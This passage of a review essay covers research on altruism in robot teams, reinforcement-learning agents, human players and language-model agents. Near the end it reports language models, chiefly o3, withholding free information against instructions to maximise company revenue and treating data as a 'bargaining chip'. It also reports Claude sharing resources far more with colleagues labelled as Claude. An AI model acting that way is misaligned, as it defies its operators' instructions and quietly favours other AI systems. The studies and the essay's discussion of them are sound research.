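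Butler, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Altruistic Safety in Coupled Multi-Agent Systems*, extend the rule from progress to safety, so that a robot can take on extra risk to protect a more important neighbour. Planning ahead came with Butler, Certório and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperative Risk-Aware Exploration in Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Systems Using Algorithmic Altruism*. Their robots explore dangerous terrain, and each one scores a whole path at once:

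u = information gained − α · overlap with other robots − λ · risk

Here λ is the robot's value and α sets the penalty for exploring the same places as others. The helper's loss from a detour is the drop in its own u, and the other robot's gain is the rise in that robot's u, so both are in the same unit. The helper weights another robot's gain by that robot's λ divided by its own. If a less valuable robot has λ = 1 and a more valuable one has λ = 4, the less valuable robot should accept a loss of 3 to give the other a gain of 1, because 4 × 1 is more than 3. The more valuable robot would not do the same, because 1/4 × 1 is less than 3.

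With these weights, any change of path that is worthwhile for one robot also raises the sum of all the robots' u, each multiplied by its λ, so the robots can improve this total without a central controller. In simulations, they overlapped less and shifted risk to the less valuable robots, while covering about as much of the map. A robot's value counts both in its own penalty for risk and again in the sum, so the same danger counts 16 times as much for the expensive robot as for the cheap one, although the expensive one is only four times as valuable. A common unit makes the comparison possible, but the designer still has to decide how much each robot should count.

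### Fruit on the far side of a desert

Hamilton's rule also suggests a way to measure how much an agent's policy favours another agent, by increasing what the agent gives up to help until it stops helping. Psychologists do something similar with animals, increasing the work needed for each reward until the animal gives up. In *Doing the right thing for the right reason*, Mao, Reinecke and colleagues (2023) applied this idea to reinforcement learning agents.

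In the world Mao and colleagues used, red and yellow fruit grow on trees and shrubs. The helper is a tall agent that can pick any fruit and digest both kinds. The recipient is a short agent that can digest only yellow fruit. It can't reach the trees, and even at a shrub it picks a fruit successfully only 30 percent of the time. The tall agent can't tell red fruit from yellow, and the short agent can't tell trees from shrubs. The short agent's attempts to pick a fruit therefore signal its goal. Mao and colleagues counted an act of help when the short agent tried and failed to pick a yellow fruit, the tall agent picked it and dropped it, and the short agent ate it.

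To make helping take up more of the tall agent's eating time, the researchers put a desert without fruit between the red and yellow patches. A wider desert took the agent longer to cross.

The short agent's reward came only from the fruit it ate. The tall agent's reward also included a term for advantageous inequity aversion, a dislike of being better off than others:

r′_tall = r_tall − β · max(r̃_tall − r̃_short, 0)

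Here r_tall is the reward for fruit, and r̃ is a running total of an agent's recent rewards. Each step multiplies the old total by 0.975 and adds the new reward, so a fruit counts for half as much after about 27 steps. If the running totals are 10 for the tall agent and 4 for the short one, a tall agent with β = 0.5 loses 3 points on that step. If the short agent has the higher total, the tall agent loses nothing.

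This term comes from *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (2018), in which agents had to clean up waste for the good of the group. In groups of five agents with inequity aversion, two learned to clean consistently. When the researchers delayed the penalty, the benefit disappeared. The term therefore seems to work partly because the penalty comes soon after a selfish choice.

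Mao and colleagues trained three tall agents, with β at 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. The desert's width was 0 or an odd number up to 15 during training, and an even number from 0 to 20 in the tests. Every test width except 0 was new to the agents, and the widest three were larger than any they had seen. Their networks were fixed during the tests, but the agents had a memory and could still adapt to each situation.

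As the desert widened and helping interfered more with the helper's own goals, the agent with β = 0.75 kept helping the most, the agent with β = 0.5 helped less, and the agent with β = 0.25 stopped altogether. The agents with a stronger aversion to being ahead (a higher β) thus reduced their help less.

Mao and colleagues nevertheless draw no conclusion about which agent is more moral. In their example, two people volunteer at a charity, and one of them stops as soon as the date they wanted to impress has left. The one who stays appears to have the better motive, but may just never change their habits. To call one agent more moral than another, Mao and colleagues therefore require that its help be less sensitive to cost and that its morally neutral behaviour still respond sensibly to cost. They tested only the first condition, and they suspect that the tall agents would probably behave much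 the same if the short agent were removed. One possible test of neutral behaviour would be to put the desert between a tall agent and its own food, and see whether it stops crossing when the trip is no longer worthwhile.

The tall agent sees only nine cells ahead, so a wide desert may also hide the short agent's attempts to pick fruit. Some of the decline in help could then come from the tall agent not seeing that the short agent needs it.

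The penalty also shrinks if the tall agent eats less. A fruit eaten while it is ahead earns 1 point, but widens the gap by 1 on that step, 0.975 on the next, and so on, for a total of 40. If the gap stays open and later rewards count in full, that fruit adds 10 points to the penalty even at β = 0.25. An agent could raise its reward by eating less, without helping anyone, and a count of helpful acts would not reveal this. Yoshida and Man's homeostatic coupling avoids this problem because the helper's own hunger also lowers its reward.

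### Cooperating only when goals overlap

Two agents can also work together without either sacrificing its own goals. In *Learning When to Cooperate Under Heterogeneous Goals*, an agent earns reward only from its own goals, but it can achieve some of them only with a partner that shares them. The paper compares this to travelling with a friend, which makes sense only if both are going the same way.

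Suppose the agent wants apples and plums. It can pick small fruit alone, but a large fruit takes two agents and is worth more. Its partner may want both (full overlap), only apples (partial overlap), or only oranges (no overlap). A goal is worth pursuing if the agent wants it and can either reach it alone or count on the partner to want it too. The agent can err by over-cooperating, such as waiting at a large plum for a partner who only wants oranges, or by under-cooperating, such as settling for a small apple when its partner would have helped with a large one.

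In the simpler of the paper's two games, the agents earn 1 point if they meet in a corner both want, while either can earn 0.2 alone in the centre. An agent loses 0.2 points if it goes to a corner its partner doesn't want, but 0.8 if it stays in the centre when its partner does want the corner. It should therefore try the corner whenever the chance of meeting its partner there is above 20 percent.

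The paper's method, GRILL, learns in two stages:

1. It first learns how to reach goals. An encoder reads recordings of other agents, cut into pieces in which the agent pursues a single goal, and gives each piece a label. A decoder learns to predict the actions from the label. The recordings do not name the goals. The decoder then becomes a policy that can pursue any labelled goal.
2. It then learns which goal to choose, using PPO and the agent's own reward.

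This division works because every agent walks to an apple the same way, but whether an apple is a good choice depends on the agent and its partner. GRILL earned more reward than plain PPO and two methods that model the partner, LIAM and OMG. In the simpler game, all the methods over-cooperated when no goals overlapped, and PPO chose the right tile less than 30 percent of the time. In the harder game, where agents foraged for fruit, GRILL pursued worthwhile goals more than 90 percent of the time in all three cases, but it under-cooperated slightly more than the other methods.

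A second version, GRILL-M, also learns to predict the partner's actions. In the foraging game, its gain over GRILL grew from 5.5 to 95.2 percent as a visible cue to the partner's goals became noisier, and reached 142.6 percent with no cue. Each percentage is relative to GRILL's result at the same noise level, so the gain probably grows partly because GRILL earns less without a good cue.

An agent trained with GRILL learns to cooperate only when it gains by doing so. If its partner needs help with a large orange but the agent is rewarded only for apples, its best policy is to walk away. In terms of Hamilton's rule, the agent gives no weight to its partner's benefit (r = 0).

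### Two farmers and their vegetables

People sometimes help strangers even when they gain nothing by it. Osborn Popp and Gureckis, in *Moment-to-moment decisions of when and how to help another person*, studied this in a video game with 314 pairs of people, who met online and played 12 rounds together. One player was a red farmer and the other a purple farmer. They took turns picking up vegetables and carrying them to a barn, and a round ended when all the vegetables were in. Either player could collect either colour, but each player's score was

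(own vegetables delivered) × (own energy left)

Walking used up energy, so collecting a vegetable for the partner lowered a player's score. The instructions never mentioned helping.

On average, players scored 5.9 points fewer in rounds where they helped, and 30.5 points more in rounds where their partner helped them. Both figures are in points, so by Hamilton's rule, helping was worthwhile on average for anyone who gave the partner's points a weight above 5.9/30.5, or about 0.19. These figures come from a statistical model of what players chose to do, so they may partly reflect differences between easy and difficult rounds.

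The researchers also varied the conditions between pairs. Walking used 1 or 2 units of energy per tile, players could or could not see their partner's score, and their backpacks were equal (4 vegetables each) or unequal (5 and 3). None of these differences between pairs clearly affected how much they helped. Within unequal pairs, though, the player with the larger backpack helped more, the only preregistered prediction that the data supported.

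The effects of individual circumstances were clearer. In the table, an odds ratio above 1 means help became more likely as the feature increased, and a ratio below 1 means less likely. The first four rows cover help at any point in a round, and the rest cover help on a particular turn. The features have different scales, so the sizes of their ratios are not directly comparable.

| Feature | Odds ratio |
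|---|---|
| Player's backpack is larger | 3.82 |
| More of the partner's vegetables | 4.66 |
| More of the player's own vegetables | 0.22 |
| Vegetables grow in patches of one colour | 0.25 |
| Partner's nearest vegetable is further away | 0.45 |
| Partner helped on the previous turn | 1.35 |
| Partner has helped more often overall | 1.26 |
| Player has more energy left | 1.27 |

Players thus responded to the distance of the next vegetable, but the study detected no response to the general penalty for walking. Osborn Popp and Gureckis caution that the design may have been too weak to detect one. A simpler explanation may be that doubling the penalty for every step doubles it for collecting a player's own vegetables as well as a partner's.

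The players also returned favours. To check that this was not just a result of where the vegetables were, the researchers simulated players who always took the nearest one. Whether the partner had just helped strongly affected a human player's chance of helping, but hardly affected a simulated player's. Unlike the human players, the short agent in the desert experiment had no way to return the tall agent's help.

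Helping was not always a sacrifice. Passing a turn used 5 units of energy, so a player who had finished collecting could sometimes save energy by picking up a nearby vegetable for the partner. Osborn Popp and Gureckis acknowledge that players may also have helped because they wanted to end the round sooner.

### Language models that withheld free help

If agents help whenever r · B is greater than C, even a slight concern for others should be enough when helping costs nothing. Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, tested this with eight language models released in 2025. Ten copies of a model played 20 rounds as employees of a company. Each employee held some of 100 pieces of information and always had two tasks, each needing four particular pieces. Employees could ask one another for pieces and send any number for free, and the sender kept a copy. Only the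 employee who completed a task earned money for it, but the instructions told everyone to cooperate and maximise the company's total revenue.

A simple program completed 204 tasks by asking for everything it needed, sending everything that others asked for, and handing in tasks immediately. The best model completed 79 percent as many tasks, and the worst completed 6 percent as many.

To find out why, Yadav and colleagues automated one side of the exchange at a time. When the system made all the requests, a model that failed to send information would still do badly. When the system answered all the requests, the model only had to ask for the right things and hand in its work. The table gives completed tasks as a percentage of the simple program's total.

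| Model | Nothing automated | Requests automated | Answers automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 78.9 | 99.1 | 89.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.7 | 90.7 | 80.3 |
| o3-mini | 50.4 | 17.2 | 92.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 45.8 | 70.5 | 75.5 |
| GPT-5-mini | 38.6 | 18.6 | 95.3 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 30.5 | 86.4 | 25.6 |
| o3 | 16.9 | 15.2 | 94.9 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 5.8 | 30.1 | 14.4 |

Three OpenAI models, o3, o3-mini and GPT-5-mini, did very well when they did not have to answer requests, and badly when they did. According to the paper, these models understood the task but withheld information. Gemini-2.5-Flash shared information readily enough but was poor at asking for what it needed.

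The evidence of withholding is strongest for o3. The models wrote private thoughts before acting each round, and the researchers searched 8,807 of these thoughts for phrases about withholding, bargaining or putting oneself first. Such phrases appeared in 39.3 percent of o3's thoughts and in none from Gemini-2.5-Pro or Claude Sonnet 4. In one, o3 called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip", although nothing in the game required a trade. Yadav and colleagues attribute the failures to a gap between the instructions, which made sharing valuable, and the payoffs, which gave the sender no reason to share.

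This explanation fits o3-mini less well. Only 0.1 percent of its thoughts contained such phrases, and according to the main results it answered 94.6 percent of requests when nothing was automated (an appendix gives 70.5 percent). When the system took over the asking, which should have made the work easier, o3-mini's output fell by two thirds. It also handed in only 61 percent of the tasks it had all the information for, compared with 95 percent before. Perhaps the many automatic requests distracted it from its own tasks. The test therefore separates unwillingness from inability less cleanly than the paper suggests.

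The researchers then tried three remedies. The first told each model to ask for what it needed, send what others asked for, and hand in finished work. The second paid the sender $1,000 for each piece, a tenth of what a task earned. The third hid how much the other employees had earned. The bonus nearly tripled o3's output, from 34 tasks to 100, while the instructions raised it by 83 percent. GPT-5-mini gained more from the instructions (99 percent) than from the bonus (75 percent), even though the researchers had classed its problem as unwillingness. Hiding the earnings helped most of the models but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's output by 15 percent, perhaps because it had used the figures to coordinate.

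The paper also reports that a model's general capability did not predict how well its team did (correlation 0.16). With only eight models, the comparison could easily miss a moderate relationship.

Rewarding agents for serving the group is different from telling them to do it. Zarov and colleagues trained agents on a collective reward, and the share of team runs in which at least one agent planned or offered to help a teammate rose from 10 percent at the start of training to nearly 60 percent towards the end. The two studies used different tasks and models, so they do not show how much of the difference between their results comes from the reward.

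### Language models that gave something up

In *The Energy Society* (2026), language-model agents need energy to stay active and can donate some to others. They almost never donated when competing, but donated much more often when they shared a goal, mainly to reactivate other agents. Some agents that had done well in competition gave away so much energy that they became inefficient or were deactivated themselves. Most donations went to the larger models.

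Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo (2026), in *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems*, tested five newer models: Kimi K3, Grok 4.3, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8. In one test, the model had just enough time on a shared computer to finish its jobs before a deadline. A second agent then arrived and could not run anything unless the model gave up some of its places in the queue. Grok gave up places most often, followed by GPT. Across all seven of the study's settings, which also included comforting other agents and protecting them in experiments, Claude came first, with considerate behaviour in 38 percent of cases, compared with 27 to 32 percent for the others. (The authors carried out the work at Anthropic, which makes Claude, or in its fellowship programme.)

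The researchers then gave Claude a choice between continuing its own task and abandoning it to help another agent with a difficult proof. Claude stayed on its own task when the other agent expressed no distress or moderate distress, and almost always helped when the distress was high. In another test, Claude could step in when one agent was abusing a second, but doing so would leave other conversations unreviewed. It always stepped in when fewer than three would go unreviewed, and did so less often as the number rose towards 200. This pattern appeared in three of the six conversations tested. Because stepping in affected the other conversations rather than any goal of Claude's own, this test shows how Claude chose where to help, but not whether it would sacrifice its own goals to do so.

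Whether Claude helped also depended on how its colleague was labelled. When it could share resources, it did so 51 percent of the time with GPT-5.5 labelled as Claude, but only 15 percent of the time with Claude labelled as GPT-5.5. The label had a significant effect, but the actual model did not. This somewhat resembles favouring relatives, though based on the label rather than actual kinship. Claude usually justified sharing with a colleague labelled as Claude by calling it efficient, and usually justified keeping resources from one labelled as another model by saying it needed to focus on its own task.

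Cassel and colleagues therefore call the concern only apparent. A model might help because it has learned to avoid text that resembles distress, follows human manners, extends its training to be helpful to other agents, or treats copies of itself as part of one larger self. Their experiments do not distinguish between these explanations. As with the fruit-pickers, a researcher would also need to know how the same model responds to increasing setbacks to its own goals when nobody needs its help.
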